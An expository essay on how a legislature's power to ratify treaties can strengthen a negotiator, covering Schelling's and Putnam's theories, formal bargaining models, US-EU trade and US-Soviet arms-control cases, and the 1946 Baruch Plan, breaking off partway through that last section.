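# Domestic ratification as bargaining leverage in negotiations over technology control

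## How a domestic veto can strengthen a negotiator

Most international agreements need two decisions. Diplomats or heads of government settle the terms with a foreign counterpart, and then someone at home decides whether those terms can take effect. The second decision is called ratification. Its best-known form is a vote in a legislature, but political scientists use the word for any domestic consent, formal or informal, without which an agreement would fail. An army or a trade union can also have the power to block an agreement.

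A negotiator who needs a legislature to ratify the agreement can promise less than one with full authority to concede, but may get better terms. If the negotiator can truthfully say "my legislature would never accept that", the other side must either give way or go without an agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, worked out the logic of this tactic, and the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, built it into a general account of how foreign negotiation and domestic politics interact. The claim that a ratification requirement helps the negotiator who has to meet it is now called the "Schelling conjecture", a name that Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, credits to the political scientist Helen Milner.

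Governments negotiating over technology have had to take legislatures into account since at least 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The plan could have become a treaty only with the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

### Schelling: the power to bind oneself

Schelling considered only the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. His main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller would accept $16,000 rather than keep it. Both prefer a sale at any price in between to no sale, so logic alone does not determine the price. Each knows that the other would accept a worse price rather than lose the sale.

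The buyer can announce that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Schelling's solution is for the buyer to sign an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. The house is worth $20,000 to him, and any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total. The seller, who can see the bet, can only accept $16,000 or keep the house. The bet strengthens the buyer's position by making any higher price a loss for him, which is the sense in which Schelling wrote that "weakness is often strength".

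The seller can get around the buyer's bet by offering the third person a small sum to release the buyer, and threatening otherwise to sell the house for $16,000, in which case the bet would pay the third person nothing. Such a commitment moves the bargaining to someone else, and it holds only if that person is hard to reach or has no motive to deal. Foreign governments can reach legislatures. Putnam observed that Japanese officials visit Capitol Hill, and British diplomats lobby Irish-American leaders, to loosen the domestic limits on an American administration.

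Schelling applied the reasoning to Washington. If the executive branch is free to make the best bargain it can over tariffs or the uses of foreign aid, it ends up conceding disputed points, because its partners know, or stubbornly believe, that the United States would sooner concede than break off the talks. But if Congress has fixed the American position by law, and plainly will not reconvene in time to change it, the executive has a firm position that the other side can see. Schelling had spent five years in Europe and Washington on foreign-aid and military negotiations, and he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he continually saw the idea borne out there.

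In that example, Congress has already set the limits in a public law and cannot change it before the negotiation ends. When the vote comes after the negotiation, the other side knows much less, because it has to guess how legislators will behave. Humphreys draws the same contrast between Schelling's constraint, which is a law, and the constraint in most ratification fights, which is people with their own aims and strategies.

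In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) disputes a maxim popular among negotiators, that a government should pick good people and then give them complete flexibility. He argues that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions". The inability must be manifest because a limit that the other side cannot see, or does not believe in, only reduces the negotiator's room to manoeuvre.

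Schelling also acknowledged the tactic's risks. Neither party can tell exactly how strong a commitment is, even the one making it. Both sides can try the tactic, though perhaps with unequal success, since public opinion ties a democratic government in ways that a totalitarian one may not be able to match. A party can also commit itself to something the other cannot accept. He imagined two bargainers who negotiate by post, each able to make an offer final by signing it. If their letters cross, each is bound to a price the other has already ruled out, and there is no sale. Two legislatures that each write a minimum into law can unintentionally produce the same result.

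A negotiator can rule out concessions if opponents at home will call even small ones appeasement, but this works only if the public learns both the opening position and the outcome. A party without this domestic pressure may therefore press for closed talks, and two parties that both fear deadlock may agree to secrecy.

In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) disputes that governments tie their hands at all. He argues that states and leaders keep their exits open because a leader without one can end up in the wrong war. He studies promises to fight, mainly in the Cold War, when having no way out could lead to nuclear war. A ratification requirement differs in that the constitution imposes it whether or not the president finds it useful. Reiter's objection has more force where leaders would have to create the constraint on purpose, for example by asking the legislature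 for a restrictive law, because a president who values a free hand has little reason to ask for one.

### Putnam: two tables and one agreement

Putnam extended Schelling's point to negotiations in which both negotiators have constituents to satisfy at home. He described a national leader as sitting at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. A move that makes sense at one table, such as raising energy prices or giving up territory, can be ruinous at the other, yet the same agreement has to pass at both. Putnam called this a two-level game. Level I is the bargaining between the negotiators, and Level II is the separate decision of each side's constituents on whether to accept the result.

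Constituents at the domestic level (Level II) can only accept or reject an agreement. Both sides must ratify identical terms, so any amendment reopens the international negotiation (Level I). Legislators therefore compare the agreement with no agreement, rather than with one they might prefer. A side's win-set consists of all the agreements its constituents would accept in such a vote.

Putnam derived two propositions from this. First, larger win-sets make a deal more likely, because an agreement has to lie inside both sides' win-sets. Second, the larger a negotiator's win-set looks to the other side, the more the other side can push that negotiator around. A small win-set therefore brings better terms but a higher risk of no agreement. American negotiators sought better terms this way during the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s. The Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that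 at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and President Carter wrote to the Panamanian leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would endanger ratification. Putnam illustrates the risk with the dispute over the Falkland Islands. Politicians in London or Buenos Aires rejected several tentative settlements for domestic reasons, and Putnam judged war virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

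A win-set is smaller when constituents lose little if talks fail, because they will accept fewer agreements. Putnam thought this was true of large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States. A two-thirds ratification rule leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority, and weak party discipline shrinks it too. Diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can sign almost anything, so they cannot convincingly claim that domestic pressure forbids a bad deal.

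The leverage also depends on what people at home disagree about. In the canal talks, Americans differed mostly over how hard to push, and nobody in the Senate was likely to complain that the United States had paid Panama too little, so the hawks at home were useful to the negotiator. In 1919, the American critics of the Versailles Treaty disagreed among themselves. Some thought it punished the losers of the war too severely, and others thought it was too lenient. Harsher terms would have won some votes and lost others, so a negotiator could not simply cite the critics as a reason to demand more. Constituents can even give the other side leverage. If they want an agreement more than their leader does, and the leader might lose office by refusing one, the other side can wait. Putnam thought that domestic discontent over the Vietnam War affected the settlement that the United States reached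 in Paris in this way.

Robert Putnam also distinguished two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a government reneges because it benefits from doing so. In involuntary defection, a negotiator intends to keep the agreement but cannot because ratification fails. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports for customs, but Congress refused. Prime Minister Sato of Japan also could not deliver on a promise about textiles that he had made to President Nixon.

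The usual remedies for cheating do little to prevent involuntary defection, in which a government wants to keep a deal but cannot get the domestic support it needs. Expecting to deal with a partner again gives a government good reason not to cheat, but it doesn't win more votes at home. Fear of involuntary defection can also be enough to stop a deal. According to Putnam, the Germans held back from economic coordination between 1985 and 1987 because they doubted that the Reagan administration could get a promised budget deficit cut through the political system, however sincere the president was. Outsiders often cannot tell involuntary defection from cheating, and a government that has simply changed its mind has a strong incentive to blame its legislature.

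### Who can block an American agreement

How much of this leverage a president can use depends on the agreement's legal form. The United States uses four forms, and different people can block each one.

| Route | What it needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Consent of two-thirds of the senators voting | 34 senators, if all 100 vote |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities in both houses | A majority in either house; under the Senate's normal debate rules, 41 senators |
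| Executive agreement | The president's decision, resting on the president's own powers or on an earlier law or treaty | Nobody by a single vote. Congress can pass a law against it, with two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes, or withhold money |
| Political commitment | The president's word, which has no legal force | Nobody. Congress can refuse the laws or money that the promise depends on, and the next president can drop it |

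A president who needs a treaty has the smallest win-set and the most convincing excuse for refusing concessions. In memoirs that Putnam quotes, President Carter called it an unhappy feature of American democracy that 34 senators could defeat any treaty, although his own negotiators had used the rule as leverage with Panama. The excuse is weaker further down the table. A president who could put the same terms into an executive agreement cannot easily blame the Senate, and a well-advised counterpart will point this out. Schelling called this reply casuistry, by which he meant releasing an opponent from a commitment by proving to him that he never really had it.

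Congress can restore the constraint by writing limits in advance into the law on which an executive agreement rests. This comes closest to Schelling's original case. Congress can also loosen the constraint. After the failure over the American Selling Price, foreign governments had reason to fear that Congress would pick apart any new trade deal, so the 1974 trade act guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on the finished agreement. This made foreign governments readier to sign, though American negotiators lost some of their ability to use Congress as leverage.

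The president can also veto an agreement on any of the four routes by declining to go ahead. Putnam cites evidence that about 80 per cent of the Senate in 1919 would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted those reservations, but Woodrow Wilson refused them. The agreements that can happen may therefore be far fewer than those that both legislatures would pass.

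### A worked example

A numerical example illustrates the two propositions. Countries A and B are bargaining over a single figure between 0 and 100, such as a price or the share of a country's laboratories open to inspectors. A wants the figure high and B wants it low. A's negotiator would accept 40 or more, and B would accept 80 or less, so they could agree on any figure from 40 to 80. If they split the difference, they settle on 60.

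Now suppose A's legislature announces that it will reject anything below 60. The possible agreements then run from 60 to 80, and the midpoint rises from 60 to 70. A gains ten points without offering anything in return. If the legislature instead insists on at least 85, B will reject any deal the legislature would pass, and no agreement is possible, even though both negotiators would have accepted any figure from 40 to 80.

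Putnam illustrated the same point with a line on which one side's minimum moves inward. The move benefits that side until its minimum passes the other side's limit, when no agreement is possible. The example of A's legislature assumes that the two sides split the difference, but that is a convention, and a harder bargainer might do better or worse. It also assumes that the legislature rules out only figures that A's negotiator was glad to lose. Humphreys notes that a smaller win-set may rule out good outcomes along with bad ones, which is easy to imagine when a negotiation covers several issues. Later formal models give different results on when the advantage survives.

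B can use the same tactic. Suppose A's legislature insists on at least 60 and B's legislature then refuses anything above 70. The range is now 60 to 70, the midpoint is 65, and A has lost half of its gain. If B's legislature instead sets its limit at 60, the only possible figure is 60. The negotiators would have settled on 60 without either legislature, but now the talks fail if either side becomes even one point firmer.

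### What bluffing does to belief

So far B has known exactly what A's legislature will accept, but real negotiators seldom have this knowledge. Putnam found that negotiators at the 1978 Bonn economic summit were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate how tightly its legislature binds it, because it knows that legislature better than the other side does, so the claim sounds plausible whether or not it is true.

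Suppose A's negotiator says that the legislature will reject anything below 60, and B cannot tell whether this is true. If it is false, A will accept 40. B makes one final offer, which A accepts or refuses. A deal at *x* is worth 80 − *x* to B, and no deal is worth zero.

Only two offers are worth considering. An offer of 60 succeeds whether or not the claim is true, and it gives B 20. An offer of 40 gives B 40 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. (Anything between 40 and 60 fails in the same cases as 40 and gives B less.) If B puts the probability that the constraint is real at *p*, an offer of 40 is worth 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. B does at least as well by offering 60 when

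20 ≥ 40 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* ≥ 0.5.

B concedes only if it thinks the constraint is at least 50 per cent likely to be real. This threshold rises with the size of the claim. For a claimed minimum of *r*, between 40 and 80, the same arithmetic gives *p* ≥ (*r* − 40)/40. B must think a claim of 50 at least 25 per cent likely to be true, and a claim of 70 at least 75 per cent likely.

If B is initially 60 per cent confident that the negotiator's domestic constraint is real, offering 40 would bring it 16 on average. Offering 60 would bring it a certain 20, so B offers 60. A negotiator with a real constraint then gets a deal that the legislature will pass. A negotiator who is bluffing also gets 60, which is 20 points more than he would have accepted, so negotiators have an incentive to bluff.

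Bluffs come to light when a legislature passes terms that its government had called impossible, or when a negotiator concedes after swearing that he could not. Schelling warned that a concession can mark an earlier commitment as a "fraud" and leave the adversary sceptical of the next one. Suppose B has heard ten such claims and believed six of them, then learns that two of those six were bluffs. Its confidence in the next claim falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Offering 40 is now worth 24 on average, more than the sure 20, so B goes back to offering 40.

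If the next negotiator is bluffing too, he takes the 40 and loses only the extra that the bluff used to bring. If his constraint is real, he has to refuse. Both sides then lose a deal at 60, which would have passed his legislature and given B 20. Even so, 40 was the better offer on the evidence B had. The old bluffs hurt the negotiator who is telling the truth, and he may belong to a different administration from the people who bluffed. Putnam says it is an open empirical question how far a reputation passes from one negotiator to the next.

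Doubt about ratification does a different kind of damage, because it leads the other side to ask for compensation. Suppose A and B have agreed on 60, which is worth 20 to B if ratified, and B sees a 70 per cent chance that A's legislature will approve. The deal is then worth only 14 to B. Asking for a lower figure to make up the difference would make approval even less likely, so B will ask for a concession on another matter. It may even exaggerate its doubt to ask for more.

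A's negotiator therefore needs B to believe both that 60 will certainly pass and that 59 will probably fail. Putnam calls a win-set with this sharp edge "kinky". Carter conveyed one in 1978, when his partners wanted him to lift controls on American oil prices. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit, then discussed his political troubles at length with Chancellor Schmidt and persuaded him that immediate decontrol was impossible but decontrol by 1981 was feasible.

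A more drastic way to prove the point is to let the legislature vote. If B's offer of 40 is not final, A's negotiator can submit it for ratification and let it fail. A negotiator who was bluffing would be reluctant to do this, because his legislature might approve the offer. But a defeat does not prove that the legislature would reject the same terms as a final offer, because legislators who expect a better offer have a reason to vote down terms they would otherwise accept. Putnam suggests that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the opposition to the Versailles Treaty in 1919, may have been doing something similar.

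## When the tactic works: models and comparative studies

Putnam's theory hardly allows for legislators who vote down one agreement in the hope of a better one. In his two-level game, a ratification requirement changes the terms only when the legislature would prefer no agreement to the deal the negotiators were about to make. A breakdown of talks over a dangerous technology might hurt everyone, including legislators. In that case they would approve almost any terms, and a foreign government that understood this would ignore a negotiator who warned that the legislature would refuse.

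### Legislatures that can afford to wait

Humphreys built a model to test whether a legislature could still matter in that situation. Two negotiators take turns making proposals. When one accepts the other's proposal, it goes to a ratifier, such as a legislature. If the ratifier refuses, nothing changes for that round and the other negotiator makes the next proposal. Everyone prefers any agreement to none, and an agreement now to the same agreement later. Every possible deal therefore lies inside the ratifier's win-set, and by Putnam's reasoning the ratifier ought to make no difference.

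The need for ratification affects the terms if the legislature would rather wait a round for one negotiator's proposal than accept the other's at once. The negotiator whose proposals it prefers then usually gets better terms, whoever makes the offer, and the other gets worse ones. A legislature normally prefers its own side's proposals, so the Schelling conjecture holds even though the legislature would never choose a final breakdown.

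Suppose a home negotiator and a foreign one are dividing a dollar, and the home legislature receives a small fraction of whatever the home side wins. Each negotiator values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now. Without the legislature, a foreign negotiator who makes the opening offer would give the home side 47 cents. With it, call the home share *x* when the foreign negotiator proposes and *y* when the home negotiator proposes, and let *d* be the value to the legislature of a dollar one round later. The legislature approves *x* only if it is at least *d* × *y*. (Its small fraction appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.) The foreign negotiator accepts *y* only if what is left, 1 − *y*, is at least 0.9 × (1 − *x*). Each proposer offers the least that will pass, which gives

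*x* = 0.1*d* / (1 − 0.9*d*).

If the legislature values a dollar in the next round at 95 cents today, the home share rises from 47 to 66 cents on the dollar. If it values that dollar at 99 cents, the home share rises to 91 cents. When legislators are patient enough, the foreign negotiator is in effect bargaining with them, because any offer they will pass is more than the home negotiator would need.

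In this example, the legislature needs a stake in the deal, but the size of that stake doesn't matter. A legislature with no stake gains nothing by holding out, so it approves any deal it is sent. A legislature no more patient than its own negotiator has no effect either. Senators with six-year terms may well be more patient than a president who wants a foreign-policy success before an election. But the example also assumes that everyone knows exactly how patient everyone else is and that talks could go on forever, so the jump to 91 cents is best read as showing only the direction of the effect.

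Humphreys also separated the issues on which the two negotiators disagree from those on which they agree. Legislators who are more extreme than their negotiator on a disputed issue strengthen him. Legislators who differ from him on an issue where the negotiators agree weaken him, because the other side can win them over by offering something he does not want. Suppose two governments dispute the number of inspections but would both like to keep the inspectors' reports secret. A legislature that insists on more inspections helps its negotiator. If its members care mainly about publishing the reports, the foreign government can offer publication and concede nothing on the number of inspections.

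A ratifier can also leave both negotiators worse off. In one of Humphreys's numerical cases, the negotiators are so impatient that they value the next round at only 40 per cent of this one, and each would sooner accept the other's favourite outcome than wait. The ratifier is very patient and must be given a concession that hurts the proposer little but his counterpart a lot. With the ratifier involved, the negotiators' payoffs fall from 9 and 10 to about 8.3 and 9.7. Humphreys treats such cases as extreme, arising when time is very short and there are few efficient ways to divide the gains.

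Earlier models disagreed about the conjecture, and his review suggests that this is because they made different assumptions about what follows a refusal. Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins showed that when ratifiers compare a deal only with the status quo, a ratifier can help or hurt either negotiator, or both. Jongryn Mo found that a stronger domestic veto could harm the negotiator, but in Mo's model domestic rivals can take over the negotiation. If a refusal leads to another round of talks, a hawkish legislature usually helps the negotiator. If it ends the talks or lets a domestic rival take over, the effect depends heavily on the preferences of those involved.

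### Constraints on both sides, and doubt about them

Most of these models put a legislature behind only one negotiator. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models constraints on both. If one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither had been constrained, and the other gets a worse one. The advantage therefore comes from being more tightly constrained than the other side, which fits the earlier arithmetic in which B's legislature took back half of A's gain.

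Leaders can also create constraints before talks begin by promising the public a particular result. In the earlier example, A and B could agree on any figure from 40 to 80 and would settle at 60. Suppose each leader can promise voters to accept nothing worse than 60, and would lose office for breaking the promise. If only one leader makes the promise, the settlement moves in that leader's favor, to 70 or 50. If both do, 60 is the only figure they can agree on, and an unexpected change in what either side can accept could prevent a deal.

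If such talks fail one time in four, two promises leave each side with 15 points on average, because a deal at 60 is worth 20 points to each. Both sides would get 20 if neither leader made a promise. Yet each leader does better by promising, whatever the other does. A's leader gets 30 instead of 20 if B's leader is silent, and 15 instead of 10 if B's leader has promised. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice makes both worse off. Closed talks can prevent this, because voters cannot hold a leader to a figure they have never heard. Both leaders might therefore want the secrecy that Schelling described, even though either would gain by breaking it alone.

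The tactic's success also depends on what each side knows about the other's legislature. When the negotiators in Tarar's model lack full information, the result can be the opposite of the Schelling conjecture. Another possible outcome is a delay that leaves both sides worse off than if neither had faced a constraint. Uncertainty can eliminate the advantage of a high constraint, though it does not always do so.

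*Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier 2000) compares two other models that reach different conclusions because they differ in who is uncertain about the legislature. Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff wanted to explain why governments sign agreements that their own legislatures then reject, so they assumed that the negotiator is unsure what the legislature at home will accept. In their model, the conjecture that domestic ratification gives a negotiator leverage holds only under limited conditions. Clark and Duchesne had earlier assumed that the negotiator knows the legislature at home but the foreign negotiator does not. In that model, a negotiator can gain by overstating the legislature's demands, because the other side learns more about the negotiator than about the legislators, who are not at the talks.

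In one model, a government may misjudge its own legislature and sign a deal that fails at home, which is called involuntary defection. In the other, only the foreign government is uncertain about the legislature, and its doubt may help a bluffer and hurt a negotiator whose constraint is real but hard to prove. A government can reduce its own uncertainty by polling legislators before talks, but legislators then have a reason to overstate their demands, since their answers will shape what the negotiator asks for.

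Negotiations over a dangerous technology are partly about dividing a gain, but controlling the technology is also partly a public good, because a country benefits from other countries' restraint whether or not it restrains itself. In a model where two governments bargain over contributions to a public good such as a stable climate, adding a ratification vote does not raise contributions. Contributions can be higher when the domestic check is instead an election, in which voters judge the government by the policy it delivers. This suggests that a president who cites the Senate might persuade another country to carry more of the burden of controlling a technology, but that there is no reason to expect the Senate's veto to increase total restraint. The total could fall if each government uses its legislature as an excuse to do less.

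### Trade disputes between the United States and Europe

Trade talks make a good test because they happen often and the two largest traders have been roughly equal in size. In 1997 the European Union had a gross domestic product of about $8.1 trillion, against $7.8 trillion for the United States. Clark and colleagues argue that the Union often did well against the Americans because it was harder to win concessions from its negotiators. The European Commission conducts the talks under a mandate from the member governments, which answer to their own voters and later approve or reject the result.

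Duchesne's 1997 doctoral thesis covered the disputes between 1975 and 1993 in which the United States invoked Section 301, a trade law that lets it retaliate against practices it considers unfair. Of 75 cases, 20 targeted the European Union. Duchesne estimated how the chance of different outcomes varied with the target's domestic institutions and other factors. American success fell quickly as the target's institutional constraints increased. The United States did much better against Japan, where a majority government faced no institutional veto in parliament.

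Europe was also the only one of the five main targets that could hurt the United States as much as the United States could hurt it. The thesis compares how much each side stood to lose from a loss of trade with the other, relative to the size of its economy. A score of 1 means equal exposure, and a lower score means the target had more to lose. The European Union scored 1.03, Japan 0.25, Canada 0.08, and Taiwan and South Korea each below 0.02. Clark and colleagues accept that this balance may explain part of Europe's success. The cases are also not a random sample, since governments that expected to lose probably settled before a formal case began. The statistics fit the Schelling conjecture, but 20 European cases cannot cleanly separate the effect of a negotiator having to satisfy many parties at home from the effect of a large market.

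They also cite evidence that complicates the European advantage, from John Odell's chapter in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson. Odell found that the United States got more from the European Community over barriers to American feed grains than it got from Brazil over a national computer programme, even though Brazil's economy was much weaker.

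Clark and colleagues follow the farm negotiation of 1986 to 1993, part of the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, most closely. The case is useful because the rules on the European side changed while the economic relationship stayed much the same. In 1987 the Americans proposed to end all farm subsidies by 2000. France and other member states could block a common position, so the Community could offer only what its most reluctant member would accept, and this offer lay outside the American win-set. A ministerial meeting in Brussels in December 1990 was supposed to complete the whole round but failed, as did another attempt a year later.

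The deadlock eased after the Community reformed its own farm policy in May 1992 and gave the Commission's negotiators more freedom. Under an American threat of trade war, the two sides reached the Blair House agreement in November 1992, which would have cut the volume of subsidised exports by 21 per cent over six years. The added freedom let the Commission make a deal, but the deal fell outside the win-set of France, the most reluctant member state, which opposed it.

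France spent the next year recovering its veto. Farmers protested, a new government took office after an election in which Blair House was a central issue, and in September 1993 the member states agreed to seek "clarification" of the deal and to approve the final package by consensus. The Americans agreed to reopen it and conceded better terms for European, and especially French, farmers. Their own domestic constraint worked against them. Congress had guaranteed a yes-or-no vote only on an agreement completed by 15 December 1993, so American negotiators had more to lose from delay as the date approached.

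This episode is the closest test of the tactic in trade, and it shows both of Putnam's effects. A tight European constraint prevented a deal for years, a looser one produced a deal that favoured the Americans more, and a restored veto moved the terms back. But other things also changed, including farm policy, the French government and the American threat. Clark and colleagues present the episode as an illustration of the conjecture, and one episode cannot show how often a restored veto would bring concessions instead of a collapse.

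### What presidents pay the Senate

A constraint can also give leverage to the people who impose it, and the president must then make concessions at home to win ratification. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, examines this in arms control, where most senators depend on a few specialists to understand the technical details of weapons and inspections.

Their model has a president, a senator whose vote decides ratification, and a specialist senator who can endorse the treaty or stay silent. The president and the specialist know whether the foreign country will keep its side of the deal, but the deciding senator does not. A hawkish president would never agree to give up weapons if he expected the other country to cheat, so his signature alone is reassuring. A strongly dovish president might want to cut military spending in any case, so the deciding senator can learn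 much less from his signature. She has to reject some of the dovish president's treaties, because otherwise he could get an unsafe treaty ratified as easily as a safe one.

The president can solve the problem by winning the specialist's endorsement, usually by promising more military spending in an area the treaty does not cover. The other senators can still learn from the endorsement, even though they know the president bargained for it, because a specialist who knew the treaty was unsafe would demand more. A modest concession is therefore a sign that the treaty is safe, but only if the other senators can see what the president promised.

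To test the idea, Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of agreements limiting American and Soviet or Russian strategic weapons. Each pair has one agreement made under a Republican president and one under a Democrat.

| Agreement | President | Main concession at home | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | New submarines and bombers that he already wanted | 88–2 |
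| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Defence budget growth of about 4 per cent, against the 3 per cent he had requested | No vote; withdrawn after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | None of substance | No votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion for nuclear modernisation over ten years | 71–26 |

Carter bargained mostly with Senator Sam Nunn, a fellow Democrat and defence specialist, who asked for real budget growth of 4 to 5 per cent. Carter later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract higher spending. Obama first promised $80 billion to win over Senator Jon Kyl, the Republican whip, and added more after the 2010 elections. Kyl withdrew his support anyway, and Obama had to find another Republican endorser, Senator Bob Corker, while keeping the package in place.

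The comparison isn't controlled. Relations with Moscow were worse in 2010 than in 2002, since Russia had invaded Georgia in between, and New START needed a new inspection system while SORT relied on an existing one. Of the 15 major arms-control agreements since 1945 on their list, Republican presidents signed nine, all of which won approval, and Democrats signed six, of which four did. The difference in approval rates is not statistically significant. The evidence that Democratic presidents have a harder time winning approval at home comes mainly from the bargaining record, which is detailed but covers only four agreements.

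These cases offer little evidence on whether Moscow made better offers because of the Senate. Kreps and colleagues treated the foreign concession as fixed in advance to concentrate on domestic politics. They point out that a dovish president could in principle use hawkish senators to get more from the other side, but also that those senators cannot credibly promise to ask for nothing further once he has signed. Nunn made his demand public in July 1979, a month after Carter and the Soviet leader signed the treaty. By then, it was simpler to meet his demand than to reopen the negotiation.

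When a senator states his terms matters for the Schelling conjecture. Stating them before signature can strengthen the negotiator, while waiting until afterwards is more likely to win concessions from the president. A foreign government that expects the president to win the missing votes with concessions at home also has less reason to offer anything itself. The Soviet Union and Russia do not seem to have objected to the extra American military spending, so the president spent money and lost political support, but neither agreement ended. Because of this spending, total military effort also fell by less than the treaty limits suggest.

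The constraint in these cases came from a small number of senators. In a Pew survey in December 2010, 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START. A foreign government judging whether such a treaty will pass may therefore learn more from a few specialists in the Senate than from public opinion. But those specialists have reasons to exaggerate, as Kyl's withdrawal after months of bargaining shows.

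### Four conditions

Taken together, the models and the studies suggest four conditions under which a domestic ratification constraint should bring a negotiator better terms.

The tactic works only if the executive cannot waive the constraint. The farm talks support this fairly well, because the terms moved towards the United States when the Commission gained freedom to concede and moved back when France recovered its veto. That is only one negotiation, though the reasoning behind the condition is strong. The arms-control cases complicate it, because a president who can win votes by offering legislators something in return faces a real constraint but can overcome it, and the other side may wait for him to do so.

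The other side must also be able to verify the constraint, though this condition is more of a conjecture. Tarar's result that doubt can reverse the advantage supports it, as does the earlier example in which old bluffs ruined a truthful negotiator's chances. But in Clark and Duchesne's model, a foreign government's ignorance makes exaggeration advantageous. The two can be reconciled if the condition applies only to truthful negotiators, because a bluffer needs the other side to be uncertain, at least until someone calls the bluff.

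The two win-sets must still overlap. This is the best supported of the four conditions, partly because it is close to true by definition. The farm talks failed in 1990 and 1991 because a real constraint was tight enough to cause deadlock. Humphreys's model shows that a legislature willing to wait can bring gains without coming anywhere near deadlock. A negotiator cannot learn from this evidence how much room is left, and both sides have reasons to conceal it.

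Finally, the other side must not be equally constrained. Formal theory supports this condition well, since Tarar finds that the advantage goes to a highly constrained negotiator facing one with a low or medium constraint. The empirical support is weaker. Duchesne found that constrained targets of American trade pressure did better, but a test of this condition would have to compare the constraints on both sides of each dispute. In the farm talks both sides pointed to difficult politics at home, and the Europeans still improved their terms in 1993. Their constraint was a member state's veto over the terms, while the American one included a deadline that made delay damaging, so counting vetoes on each side would have been a poor guide to which government had to give way.

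## The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to put the technology under an international authority. Its negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, needed the agreement of the Soviet Union and then a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate had 96 members, so 33 of them could defeat a treaty. If the Schelling conjecture held, Baruch should have been able to use the risk of a Senate defeat to get better terms from Moscow.

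The Baruch Plan began with a committee that Secretary of State James Byrnes set up in January 1946, under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on the international control of atomic energy. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The board largely followed the ideas of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Acheson sent the resulting *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson 1946) to Byrnes on 17 March. Its central idea was that inspection alone could not control atomic energy, so an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make material for a bomb, and license harmless uses by governments. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed.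 The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) calls this the most detailed proposal for international control produced in the United States.

### Choosing a negotiator for the Senate

The Senate intervened before Baruch was appointed. In December 1945 Byrnes went to Moscow to agree on a United Nations commission for atomic energy, which was to work in stages, starting with the exchange of basic scientific information and ending with inspection. According to TIME's *Safety in a Package*, leading senators warned Byrnes before he left that this order would release too much information before any real safeguards existed. The communiqué still included the stages, so Arthur Vandenberg, the Republicans' leading voice on foreign policy, went to the White House with the support of many other senators. Truman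 promised him that the United States would release no atomic secrets until a full security system was working, and the State Department assured him that the four stages were really meant to be simultaneous.

Senate pressure therefore changed how the United States interpreted a text that the Soviet Union had already accepted. Byrnes knew of the senators' worries while still negotiating. In *Letter from Harry S. Truman to James Byrnes*, Truman (1946) complained that the only message he had received from Byrnes in Moscow was a reply to one about Truman's interview with the Senate's atomic energy committee.

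Truman then delayed choosing a representative for the new commission. At a press conference on 14 March 1946, he said he had hoped Congress would first pass a law on atomic energy. He said the appointment did not legally require one, but a law would give the appointee "a better chance to speak for the United States" (Truman Library, 1946). Congress was still debating its bill three days later, when he asked Baruch to take the post.

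Baruch was 75 and had advised presidents since the First World War. The usual explanation for his appointment is that Truman and Byrnes wanted someone whom senators trusted. He had long-standing friends in Congress, and conservative senators who would have distrusted a treaty written by scientists and State Department officials might accept one that he had negotiated. On this explanation, Truman and Byrnes were trying to make ratification easier, whereas a government seeking leverage abroad would prefer a Senate that is visibly hard to please.

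The appointment also gave Baruch power over the people who had appointed him. If he had walked out, senators could have concluded that the plan was dangerous, so his position resembled that of the specialist senators in the arms-control cases. He disliked the idea of presenting somebody else's report, which was already public, and feared that it would limit him. According to histories of the episode, he threatened to resign unless he had a real say in the policy. The threat was credible because, at his age and with his fortune, he did not need the post.

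After several months of argument, Baruch accepted most of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change concerned enforcement, which the Acheson–Lilienthal report had deliberately left out to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on specific penalties that no great power could veto in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he left more of the mining and refining to private industry and wanted a survey of Soviet raw materials as a first step, before the United States had revealed anything comparable. They suggest three motives for his changes, none of which is winning over the Senate: to appear as the author of the plan, to limit the American loss if the Soviet Union reneged, and to protect private business in the nuclear industry.

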